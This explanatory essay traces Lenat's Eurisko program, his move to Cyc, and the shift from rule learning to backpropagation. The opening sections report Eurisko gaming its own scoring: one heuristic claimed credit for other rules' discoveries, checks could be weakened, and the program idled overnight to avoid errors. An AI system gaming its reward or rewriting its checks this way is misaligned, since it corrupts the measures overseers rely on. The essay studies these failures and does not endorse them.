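Deleting H59 would not have stopped another heuristic from doing the same thing, and Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would include any safeguard he added.

Suppose he had added a check that gave a heuristic credit for a concept only if it had run during the task *and* had created the concept. H59 would fail this check. But Eurisko sometimes changed AND to OR, as it did with H12, and after that change H59 would pass because it had run during the task. Its Worth would rise again. The Worth of the heuristic that had weakened the check would also rise if H59 shared the credit with it, or if the program judged the change by the high Worth that followed. That increase would favor keeping the weaker check.

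Lenat's solution was a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. This was a retreat from his original design, in which even the control loops were units that heuristics could edit. He does not say what the protected code contained or whether any heuristic later bypassed it. Protecting a check stops heuristics from rewriting it but doesn't make it a good measure. A heuristic could still pass a check that it had created a concept by producing many trivial ones.

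### The heuristic that deleted itself

Eurisko also created a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that the program should eliminate them. Lenat called it part of a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program. The heuristic was itself machine-made and was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, so the problem ended without human intervention.

In a 1984 retelling of Lenat's story, it was the very first to be removed. The retelling adds that Eurisko had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, which is plausible but is not in Lenat's paper.

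Unlike H59, this heuristic was easy to understand. Anyone who read it would have known that it could destroy most of what the program had learned about making discoveries. But Lenat usually read the results only the next morning, and a readable rule gives no protection if it takes effect before anyone reads it. The order of the deletions saved the other heuristics. If the program had reached this one last, Lenat would have needed a saved copy to get the rest back.

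### The readers were mostly Lenat

Lenat was unusually well prepared to read Eurisko's rules. He had built the program, chosen most of the slot names and written many of the original rules. He could also supply meaning that was missing from a record, as he had when he named AM's bags of identical symbols "Numbers". His success doesn't show that a stranger could have understood the rules too.

According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, few people saw AM or Eurisko firsthand, and Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself. White_Flame found the recovered code dense and often uncommented. The units were meant to spare users from reading such code, but users sometimes had to read it anyway, as the endless loop in the March log shows.

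Outside experts watched the program and worked with it, and Gibbons helped steer the chip project. Lenat does not report whether any of them could predict what a rule would do, or find a faulty one without his help. When he wrote his main paper, he still described new users adding their own rules as something that would happen later. He expected some of them to understand only partly what the slot names meant, and to write checks that were meant to be quick but took longer to run than the full ones.

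Nobody tested Eurisko's explanations on other users, and the controlled studies of how well people read learned rules used other systems. Lenat had planned for Eurisko to distinguish between teaching a user, learning from one and solving a problem together. In 1983 he still thought this was important but had done little work on it.

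## Why did Lenat abandon Eurisko?

Lenat stopped working on Eurisko in 1984, when he left Stanford to start Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He later said that Eurisko had started with too little knowledge to keep learning. He had blamed something else while he was still working on the program, and when he gave the later explanation he was also making the case for Cyc.

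Lenat continued the research after he retired from the fleet game. He stayed out of the 1983 tournament because the organisers had threatened to end the contest. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) dates his work on AM and Eurisko to 1975–1984 and the start of Cyc to September 1984, which leaves no gap between the projects.

### Too little to start from

Lenat gave his fullest explanation in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), a paper he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum. They argued that a program learns by relating new things to what it already knows, so one that knows little will learn slowly. It cannot easily tell which of its new generalisations will be useful, and it has few other subjects to draw analogies from. They wrote that this is "what ultimately doomed AM and Eurisko", and compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and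 too far from the nearest trees. They thought the programs probably had enough methods but not enough facts.

Lenat's figures for AM suggest how a program could run out of discoveries. He estimated that each discovery used about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. By those figures, a program makes about as many discoveries as it has heuristics. Eurisko could write new heuristics, but it needed other heuristics to do so, and those could run out in the same way.

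Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that Eurisko ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields, but not how its rate of discovery changed over that time. The obvious test was to give Eurisko a large stock of general knowledge and see whether it discovered more, but no such stock existed in 1984.

Eurisko's best results also appear to conflict with this explanation. The program did well at designing fleets and three-dimensional chips, where everyday knowledge mattered little, and in 1983 Lenat thought its lack of common sense had helped it win the fleet game. Both views can be true if common sense matters less within one simulated field than in moving between fields. Eurisko could explore the fleet game for months, but only after Lenat had described the game to it.

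### What Lenat had said in 1983

In 1983 Lenat put much of the blame on how programs represent their concepts. In a conference paper that year (summary reprinted in the blog post *Doug Lenat*, 2023), he and Brown argued that finding a suitable representation was as serious a problem as getting knowledge from experts. They were trying to get Eurisko to extend its own set of slots.

Four years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum rejected that diagnosis. They had expected computer time to be the limit and had "hoped for" a need to learn new representations. They now thought Eurisko lacked a large part of what they called consensus reality, the things everybody knows and nobody bothers to state, such as that water flows downhill.

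The tone of Lenat's writing also changed. In the summary of his main 1983 paper, he wrote that the program had discovered "some very powerful new concepts, designs, and heuristics". In 1984 Lenat and Brown compared AM and Eurisko to a new generation of perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, without many of the old kind's limitations. Yet Lenat (1995) recalled that he and his colleagues were already pessimistic about machine learning in the early 1980s, when everyone else was enthusiastic. The 1983 papers show little of that pessimism. He may have kept his doubts to himself, or remembered them as starting earlier than they did.

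### Typing, bugs and a decade of funding

Before Eurisko could work on a subject, someone had to describe it. Lenat typed in 146 units for the fleet game and made 200 for Lisp functions. Wolfram traces Cyc back to this need for human knowledge. Lenat seems more likely to have disliked starting again for each subject than to have disliked typing, since he expected Cyc to need hundreds of thousands of records. The units for weapons were of little use in number theory, whereas every later program could use a description of everyday life.

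Eurisko's trouble with changing its own code is a weaker explanation for why Lenat abandoned it. Its attempts to improve its control loops always produced bugs, and the case of H59 had shown that Eurisko could corrupt its own scoring. Lenat described another problem, not mentioned in his 1983 paper, in a chapter for *HAL's Legacy*, a 1990s book about the computer in the film *2001*. He often came in to find that Eurisko had done nothing for most of the night. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and the easiest way to make no errors was to stop. Lenat had to add a rule against this that the program could not modify.

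Because of such failures, Eurisko needed supervision, which must have made it less attractive as a program that would improve by itself. However, Lenat did not give the failures as a reason for stopping. By 1987 he and Feigenbaum were arguing that intelligence needs no sophisticated new control structure, because strategies for controlling a program are just more knowledge. If so, there was little to gain from teaching Eurisko to rewrite its control loops.

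Lenat's new project, Cyc, was attractive. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared programs' lack of common-sense knowledge to a mattress in the road. Each researcher drives around it to finish a narrow system in six months, and nobody stops for a decade to pull it away. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had set up in response to a large Japanese computing programme, took on Cyc and supported it for about ten years, which gave Lenat time to work on the problem.

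The dates fit this reason best, since Lenat went straight from one project to the other. But the offer is hard to separate from the shortage of knowledge, because it would have meant little to someone who did not already want to build a huge collection of facts. The account of Eurisko's failure also served as an argument for Lenat's new project, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else, even though the account may be right.

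### Cyc: knowledge first, learning later

Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to fix what they called brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to work well within their subject but fail completely just outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots, might diagnose measles. People fail more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general knowledge of electronics, then try turning the circuit off and on, and finally try hitting it.

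Understanding language takes the same kind of knowledge. "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen" have the same grammar, but a reader knows that the first pen is an enclosure and the second is for writing, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens.

Lenat's team therefore went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts it stated than for what the writer had assumed the reader already knew. An article might mention that a furnace uses up coke, a fuel made from coal, to turn ore into metal. The writer does not add that the metal must be worth more than the coke or the ore, because any adult can work that out. The team entered this unstated fact, then the more general one that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

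The plan had three stages. First, people would enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough knowledge to learn faster by reading. Learning by discovery was still Lenat's goal, but he had moved it to the last stage. Once the system had read what humanity knew, it would have to do its own research, as he had tried to get AM and Eurisko to do.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that full common sense would take about a million frames, which are records much like Eurisko's units. In one calculation, they multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. In another, they assumed that a person stores four new things an hour from birth to age 21. They counted this as 200,000 hours, including sleep, which gives 800,000. They thought 20 to 50 percent of the total would be enough in practice.

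They also listed some shortcuts that they thought the evidence ruled out. One was the wish that "our neural net were big enough".

### What became of it

By 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994. He thought that at roughly that point it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself. He jokingly proposed 1 September 1994 as the date when machines would learn, and looked forward to being "rehabilitated" as a learning researcher.

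In 1994 Cyc had about a million assertions. This count is only roughly comparable with Lenat's forecast, because the team had replaced Cyc's frames with a more expressive logical language around 1990 and re-entered much of the material. In 1995 Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp. According to Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), Cyc eventually took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to reach 30 million rules. The table compares Lenat's 1987 and 1989 forecasts with the outcome, without adjusting for inflation.

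| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Work | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Size | Under a million frames | About 1.5 million terms by 2017 |
| Learning mostly by itself | Late 1994 | Not reached |

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that, after 31 years, the people behind Cyc had announced it was ready for commercial use. Lenat spoke of its "doneness" and thought that most of what was missing was in particular specialities, such as finance. Cyc already had some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to let medical researchers ask questions about heart and chest surgery in ordinary English.

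Opinions of Cyc differ widely, partly because people have judged it by different standards. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called it a "catastrophic failure" in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* because it needed endless data and could not develop on its own. Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence and thought the company's secrecy had made matters worse. Wolfram called it a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

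Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, was much more favourable. He thought Cyc was the first project to show that written symbols and explicit reasoning could cover a significant part of common sense, and that no other knowledge base could express as wide a range of human thoughts, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*. Both he and Liu could be right, because a collection of knowledge can be rich and useful to the people who work with it without ever starting to learn by itself.

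In 2023, the year he died, Lenat was still recommending Cyc's approach. He and Marcus argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, could learn from it. Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from, so a person can check its conclusions. They acknowledged that reasoning in a language as expressive as Cyc's is slow. Cyc relied on more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, and in 2010 the team switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

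After Lenat's death, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists in AI.

### Cyc and Eurisko never met

Cyc was the closest thing to a test of Lenat's explanation for Eurisko's failure, and the result did not support it. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million assertions. If a term in Cyc is roughly what Lenat and Feigenbaum meant by a frame, it also had far more than the 200,000 to 500,000 frames they had asked for. The rapid learning they expected had still not begun.

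Lenat could have replied that the first estimate was too low. In 1989 he was already writing of tens of millions of facts, heuristics, stories and other items, although Cyc eventually reached that range too. Alternatively, the entries may have been the wrong kind of knowledge. In 1989 Lenat also described another route, giving a system a body and the instincts and senses of a newborn child, then letting it play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten, but he chose to enter facts instead.

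But nobody seems to have connected a learner like Eurisko to Cyc's knowledge to test whether it would keep making discoveries. White_Flame, who found Eurisko's source code, writes that Lenat originally intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for Eurisko's discovery engine. Cyc did help to extend itself in small ways, by predicting some of the new entries when an editor copied and changed a record, and by checking for conflicts and gaps. This sped up the typing, but it was far from the third stage of the plan.

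### Why other researchers did not carry on

Lenat never published Eurisko's code, so anyone who wanted to continue his work on it had to rebuild it first. Ken Haase tried this at MIT in the mid-1980s with Cyrano. He worked from Lenat's papers, scattered conversations with Lenat, and a few hours with Eurisko at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In a 1986 memo, Haase said that his prototype copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation, and reproduced about half of what Lenat had reported for AM. He didn't specify which half, but this is one of the few independent checks on Lenat's results.

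The rebuilding led Haase to a different explanation for why discovery stops. He saw discovery as a cycle in which a program studies its concepts, forms new ones and then studies those. If the program cannot use its new concepts in the next round, the cycle stops.

One of AM's better heuristics passes this test. If an operation works on some class of things, and part of that class is interesting, the heuristic is to study the operation on that part alone. AM used it to go from adding numbers to adding primes. The result is another operation, so AM could apply the heuristic again. Canonize fails the test because it made bags of identical symbols that it could not analyse any further.

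The cycle matters because it quickly enlarges the range of possible concepts. A program that starts with 100 concepts and makes new ones by combining two at a time has at most 10,000 combinations to try, few enough to check them all. If it can also combine the results, the next round has up to 100 million. Haase noted that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting point and the operation for finding divisors was only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes, because it could then build on them.

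Haase's first version of Cyrano stored its concepts in frames, as Eurisko did. He gave up frames for reasons he explained in a memo, *Why Representation Language Languages are No Good*, and instead arranged all concepts in a lattice, a network that runs from general types to specific ones. If the program defines bachelors as things that are both men and unmarried, it places them below both types in the lattice. A new type has the same form as the old ones, so the program can always use it in further definitions.

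Cyrano also put conjectures in the lattice. For each one, it set up a class of cases to test and a class of cases that would confirm it, and anything in the first class but not the second was a counterexample. Haase also dropped Eurisko's numerical priorities for tasks. Cyrano instead worked through one group of related tasks at a time, and it could form new groups based on the tasks' results.

Lenat had tried to keep Eurisko going by letting heuristics revise other heuristics. Haase thought it an unfair "blanket condemnation" to say that this had failed and that general rules for forming concepts had replaced it. He argued that good rules for forming concepts would keep a program running, but that it would still need to revise its heuristics to keep finding useful things.

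In 1987, Lenat blamed a lack of common-sense knowledge, while Haase blamed rules whose products the program couldn't use. Both faults could have been present, but they call for different repairs. A million facts about everyday life would not have enabled Canonize to analyse its own results. Haase's repair was also largely untested. He wrote that year that his program Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how to choose among the many concepts it could form. He completed a doctoral thesis on discovery in 1990, but Cyrano did not lead to a line of successors. By then most of the field was turning to other kinds of learning.

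### The code in the Stanford archive

In later decades, when people asked Lenat for the programs, he said he had kept no copy. But in his thesis, he had named the directory and the four files that contained AM, and invited anyone who wanted to "steal AM" to take them all. In November 2023, White_Flame searched for those file names and found them in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's area of the archive also held Eurisko and files related to Traveller. Earlier searches had missed these files because they were password-protected.

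Eurisko now runs under Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat used. The repository for the runnable copy has instructions for compiling, loading and starting the program, which then runs until the user presses control-D. The repository contains no results from any runs, so it does not confirm Lenat's published figures or his accounts of what Eurisko discovered.

With the code, researchers can try to repeat some of Lenat's experiments. The easiest to check may be the one in which Eurisko applied a heuristic to itself, first without and then with four heuristics it had learned. Researchers could repeat both runs and have other people judge which of the new rules are useful. The Traveller files might allow a contest between Eurisko and a simple simulator that keeps whichever fleet wins. Researchers could also test Lenat's 1987 explanation on a small scale, by adding a few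 thousand units of general knowledge and checking whether Eurisko makes more worthwhile discoveries before it stops finding them.

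## Why did machine learning turn from rules to weights?

Eurisko was one of several programs that learned rules in the early 1980s, and descendants of some others are still in everyday use, so its failure does not explain why machine learning turned to weights. In 1986, two years after Lenat stopped work on Eurisko, Ross Quinlan published a full account of a successful rule learner called ID3, and a paper in *Nature* showed how to train neural networks with intermediate nodes. For about a decade, the two methods were often similarly accurate, and ID3 was far faster. Networks later became more accurate, mainly on images, speech and language, once there was enough computing power and data to train very large ones.

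### Rule learners with a target

Eurisko looked for anything interesting. Most other rule learners had a definite goal, which made it much easier to tell good rules from bad ones.

LEX, a program by Tom Mitchell and colleagues, solved integrals. It started with the legal steps for rewriting a formula and had to learn when each was worth using. *Learning from Solution Paths*, by Sleeman, Langley and Mitchell, explains that LEX first solved a practice problem by searching, then used the steps it had tried as examples. Steps on the path to the solution were good examples, and steps that left it were bad ones unless a little more searching showed that they could also lead to a solution. For each heuristic, LEX kept a range of possible versions that fitted the examples so far. The more of these versions matched a new formula, the more relevant the heuristic probably was.

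Pat Langley's SAGE did something similar with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. After solving a puzzle, SAGE tried it again. When it made a wrong move, it compared the situation with the last one in which that kind of move had been right, and turned the differences into conditions for new rules. In *Learning to Search*, Langley (1984) reported that a later version learned useful heuristics in six kinds of task. It could apply them to larger versions of a puzzle, but had difficulty when the starting position or goal changed.

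Like Eurisko, both programs learned when to do something, but they did not invent concepts or choose their own subjects. They used solved problems to determine which moves deserved credit. A rule like H59, which put its name on other rules' discoveries, would have gained no credit in these programs, because their rules could only propose steps towards a solution.

ID3 learned from examples that someone had already sorted into classes. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986), the motive is the knowledge bottleneck: interviewing an expert typically produced a few rules a day, while a complex expert system might need thousands. One example in the paper has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some activity and 5 not. ID3 measures the uncertainty about a morning's class in bits:

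−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940

This measure is 0 when every example is in the same class and 1 when they are evenly split. ID3 then calculates how much each question would reduce it. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable, as are all four overcast ones and three of the five rainy ones. Knowing the outlook reduces the average uncertainty to 0.694 bits, a gain of 0.246. Humidity gains 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 puts the outlook question first. It then repeats the process within each group. The finished tree classifies a morning as suitable if it is overcast, sunny with normal humidity, or rainy without wind, and it classifies all 14 mornings correctly.

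ID3 found correct decision trees for sets of up to 30,000 examples, and Westinghouse credited a commercial descendant of ID3 with raising revenue by more than ten million dollars a year. But ID3 could only choose among the attributes people gave it, whereas Eurisko could create new ones.

Programs in inductive logic programming, a field that took shape around 1990, learn rules about relations between things. Given a list of parents and sisters and some examples of aunts, a program might learn that A is B's aunt if A is a sister of one of B's parents. ID3 cannot express this rule because it tests only the listed attributes of one object, and the rule involves a third person, the parent. Some of these programs were closer to Eurisko because they also invented intermediate relations, but they did so to explain given examples.

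### How backpropagation works

The ships example needed only one layer of intermediate nodes. Backpropagation works for any number of layers. Several people found versions of it independently, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave this account of the steps:

1. **Run the network forwards.** Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a smooth curve to the next layer.
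2. **Measure the error.** This is half the squared difference between each output and its target, added up over all the outputs.
3. **Work backwards from the outputs.** For each node, calculate how fast the error would change if that node's output rose slightly. This depends only on the nodes it feeds into, which the calculation has already covered.
4. **Adjust the weights.** Move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

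Suppose a node feeds two later nodes through weights of 2 and −1, and the error rises at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 as the total inputs to those later nodes increase. The error then rises at a rate of 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.5 as the first node's output increases. If the slope of that node's curve is 0.2, the error rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 as the node's total input increases. For a weight that multiplies an incoming value of 0.8, the rate is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With a step size of 0.5, training lowers that weight by 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04.

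Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Each person had a separate input, and nothing in the inputs indicated nationality or generation. Yet one of the six nodes that received information about people learned mainly to separate the English from the Italians. Another represented generation, and a third represented the branch of the family.

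This was what Samuel had wanted for his checkers program, a way for it to invent its own measurements. But the new measurements had no labels, so people had to work out what the nodes represented by looking at the weights afterwards. Even for this small network, the team had added a procedure that kept shrinking unneeded weights to make the rest easier to interpret.

### Which way to change things

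When Eurisko changed an AND to an OR in H12, it learned that this edit was bad, but not which of the many other possible edits would be better. Backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether to raise or lower it and how much difference this would make. Testing a million weights one at a time would take a million runs of the network, but backpropagation gets all million answers with roughly as much computation as a few runs.

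Small changes to weights have small effects. Lenat's specialised slots had also made most edits to heuristics harmless, but knowing that an edit does no harm is little help in deciding what to try next.

Calculation can also guide rule learning, as when ID3 chooses which question to ask. But ID3 considers questions one at a time, and some patterns only appear when several inputs are taken together. Rumelhart and colleagues used the example of a row of six inputs, each on or off. The task is to tell whether the row reads the same in both directions. Of the 64 possible rows, 8 are symmetrical. Knowing any one input leaves the chance of symmetry at one in eight, so ID3's first question has a gain of zero whichever input it chooses. A version that stops when no question has any gain would stop immediately. One that continued could build a correct tree, but it would need 22 endpoints, and that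 number would roughly double with each extra pair of inputs.

The network solved the problem with two intermediate nodes, after 1,425 passes through the 64 rows. In each node, inputs at matching positions had equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical row added up to zero. The weights for the three pairs were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row added up to zero.

Training that follows the error downhill can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely had this problem, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections created ways around the minimum. AM's definitions, by contrast, became harder to change usefully as they grew longer.

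### Trees and networks on the same data

None of this shows that networks were more accurate in practice. In *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) compared ID3 with backpropagation and with the perceptron, which has no trained intermediate nodes. They trained each method on two-thirds of the examples and tested it on the rest. The figures below are averages over ten random splits.

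| Task | ID3 correct | Perceptron correct | Backpropagation correct | ID3 training time | Backpropagation training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 89.0% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 2.7 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Chess endgames | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.3% | 33 seconds | 9.6 hours |
| Hearing disorders | 75.5% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 66 seconds | 5.3 hours |
| Heart disease | 71.2% | 60.5% | 80.6% | 69 seconds | 1.1 hours |
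| Sounds of the letter A | 63.1% | 57.2% | 66.4% | 6.3 minutes | 65 hours |

Backpropagation's lead over ID3 was statistically significant only on the soybean and heart disease tasks, and it took about 150 times as long to train on average. A researcher in 1991 therefore had little reason to choose it over ID3 for most of these tasks.

Heart disease was the only task with numerical measurements, which suggests that networks handled these better. ID3 has to split each measurement at a threshold, while a network can use the exact value. But the evidence was mixed. In another study from that time, a similar tree program beat backpropagation on two of four data sets with numerical measurements.

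Shavlik and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the data. With random errors in the examples, backpropagation did better on soybeans and chess, and ID3 did better on hearing disorders. With missing values, backpropagation did better overall. A likely reason is that a decision tree tests features in order, so one wrong value near the top can send a case down the wrong branch, while a network combines evidence from all the inputs, so the correct values can outweigh a wrong one.

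Adding up evidence also suits rules such as "at least 5 of these 10 signs are present". A network can express this with ten equal weights and a threshold, but a list of if-then rules needs 252 rules, one for each combination of five signs. This may explain a larger gap in a DNA study, also involving Shavlik and Towell, on recognising sequences that help switch genes on. Backpropagation got 92 percent right and ID3 got 82 percent. In principle both methods could represent any rule over yes-or-no inputs, but they differed in which rules were short and easy to find.

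Shavlik and colleagues thought the most likely explanation for the simple perceptron's good results was that experts had chosen the features so carefully that the classes were easy to separate. The chess positions, for example, came with 36 high-level features that had taken considerable human effort to devise.

### Reading English aloud

Tom Dietterich had complained that nobody tested the explanations for AM's success, and he later ran the kind of study he had asked for on ID3 and backpropagation. *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping* (Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri, 1995) trained both on 1,000 words and tested them on another 1,000. The input was a letter and the three on either side of it, and the output was that letter's sound and stress. Backpropagation got 70.6 percent of letters right and ID3 got 65.6 percent.

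They tested three explanations for the gap. The first was that ID3 had fitted its trees too closely to the training words, but simplifying the trees did not help. The second was that the network's outputs shared intermediate nodes, while ID3 built 26 separate trees. Sharing helped the network, but removing it did not make the network's mistakes more like ID3's.

The third explanation was that the network's continuous numbers captured statistical information that ID3 missed. To test this, the team gave both methods a table of pronunciations for common letters and letter pairs in the training words, and had them choose the closest match. ID3 rose to 73.3 percent and backpropagation to 73.7, a difference that could be chance, so most of the network's advantage had come from information that a simple table could supply.

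Dietterich and colleagues concluded that ID3 with this addition was clearly the better choice for such tasks because it was much easier and faster to use. With further improvements and 19,003 training words, ID3 got 91.4 percent of letters right. The researchers could not test backpropagation in a similar set-up because it would have taken too much computing. Human judges also found that the improved ID3 system, which learned without a neural network, significantly outperformed DECtalk's hand-written pronunciation rules.

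### Images and faster computers

The evidence in 1991 suggested that ID3 also scaled better than backpropagation. Shavlik and colleagues noted that ID3's training time grew in proportion to the number of examples, while backpropagation's seemed to grow with the cube of the number of weights. But a larger network could be worth the extra training time. In Dietterich and colleagues' study, increasing the number of intermediate nodes from 40 to 160 raised accuracy on a set of check words from 67.0 to 70.7 percent. This surprised the team, who had expected about 80 nodes to be enough.

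Images made the difference between the methods much clearer. A chess expert can list useful features of a position, but a program receives a picture as thousands of brightness values. One pixel gives almost no information about whether the picture shows a dog, just as one input gives none about symmetry. The program has to build intermediate features such as edges, textures and shapes, and backpropagation can train them all together.

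This still needed far more computing than anyone had in 1991, when the networks in the comparison averaged about 150 nodes. Training a network is mostly multiplication and addition that many processors can do at once, which suited the graphics chips developed for video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two of these chips to train a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Researchers soon used much larger networks for speech and language too, and today's large language models still learn by backpropagation.

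*Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, describes early rule-based systems as transparent but brittle, and hard to scale in complex, noisy settings. That description fits images and speech well, but is less apt for the smaller tasks of the 1990s, many of which ID3 handled about as accurately as a neural network.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in computers, gave the best-known argument for scale in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The general methods he recommended were search and learning.

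The argument is stronger against Cyc, whose knowledge was entered by hand, than against Eurisko, because Sutton wanted programs that could make discoveries for themselves. Eurisko also used a great deal of computing for its time. But more hours of computing did not reliably produce better heuristics, so Eurisko could not benefit from faster machines as a neural network could.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people still supply much of the knowledge in successful networks. For instance, people designed the structure that lets image networks recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. He also objected to how much data and energy the networks need, and doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper as quickly as before.

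Brooks was right that human design had not disappeared, though much of it had moved from facts about dogs or chess to the structure of the network and the choice of data. Sutton's forecast has held up well since 2019, as larger models have continued to improve. But his argument supports any method that makes good use of computing, whether or not its knowledge is in weights, and learned trees can use more computing too.

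### Where trees still compete

Trees have done best on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as patient records or loan applications. People have already chosen meaningful columns, as they had in the data sets of 1991, so there is less need to invent features. The strongest tree methods usually use gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their answers.

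Neural networks have recently caught up on tables of data as well. In a January 2025 *Nature* paper, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a network that trains once, on millions of artificial tables, and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. *TabArena* (2025), a comparison by Nick Erickson and colleagues on 51 data sets, found that boosted trees were still competitive. Other networks had caught up with them when given enough time and when several were combined, and pre-trained models like TabPFN did best on the smaller tables. A newer version of TabPFN, released that November for tables of up to 50,000 rows, overtook tuned trees on the same benchmark.

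Boosted trees are no more interpretable than a neural network. Suppose a model has 500 trees, each of which checks six conditions before it outputs a number. To follow one prediction, a reader would have to work through 3,000 conditions and add up 500 numbers. Changing the armour threshold in the ships example would take more than editing one line, because hundreds of trees might contain slightly different thresholds for armour.

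Even without boosting, trees can be too large to read. Dietterich and colleagues' 26 pronunciation trees became 6,988 rules when converted. Quinlan acknowledged in 1986 that experts often recognised little in trees for their own subject, and he considered this the main obstacle to building large expert systems this way. He described a possible solution by Alen Shapiro, who had divided a "totally opaque" tree into nine small ones that each made sense to an expert. Someone first had to break the problem into meaningful intermediate concepts, because ID3 could learn a small tree for each concept but could not choose the concepts itself.

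Stan and colleagues note that purely symbolic rule learning remains an active research field. They also report that some researchers reject the idea that a model must give up accuracy to be readable.

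## Do learned rules help the people who read them?

Reading learned rules has helped experts find a dangerous error in a medical model and helped students apply a concept they could not work out for themselves. It has not reliably taught people a skill or made them better at noticing a model's mistakes. In a 2025 trial with 144 people, explanations of a machine-learned strategy made no measurable difference overall.

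Learned rules might help a reader predict what a model will do, correct it, learn something from it, or trust it to the right degree, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Most studies measure only one or two of these.

### What Michalski and Michie asked for

Ryszard Michalski, one of the founders of rule learning, argued in 1983 that the results of machine learning should resemble the descriptions a human expert might write after studying the same data. He wanted each part to make sense as a single piece of information and translate directly into ordinary language. A rule can meet these requirements of form without helping the reader.

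In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a stricter standard with three grades of machine learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates them roughly as follows:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches the result to a person, who then performs better than they could have by studying the data alone.

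*Learning to Play* (2026) rates most modern machine learning, including the Go program AlphaGo, as only weak by this standard. Eurisko's records would probably have qualified for the middle grade. Nobody measured whether they qualified for the top grade, and the main evidence is Lenat's own experience of reading them.

The top grade makes readability measurable. Researchers give one group the examples alone and a similar group the examples with an explanation, then test both on new problems. The effect of the explanation, which can be negative, is the second group's average score minus the first's.

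### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable rules comes from a medical project in the 1990s. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals. They wanted to identify patients whose risk of death was low enough for treatment at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

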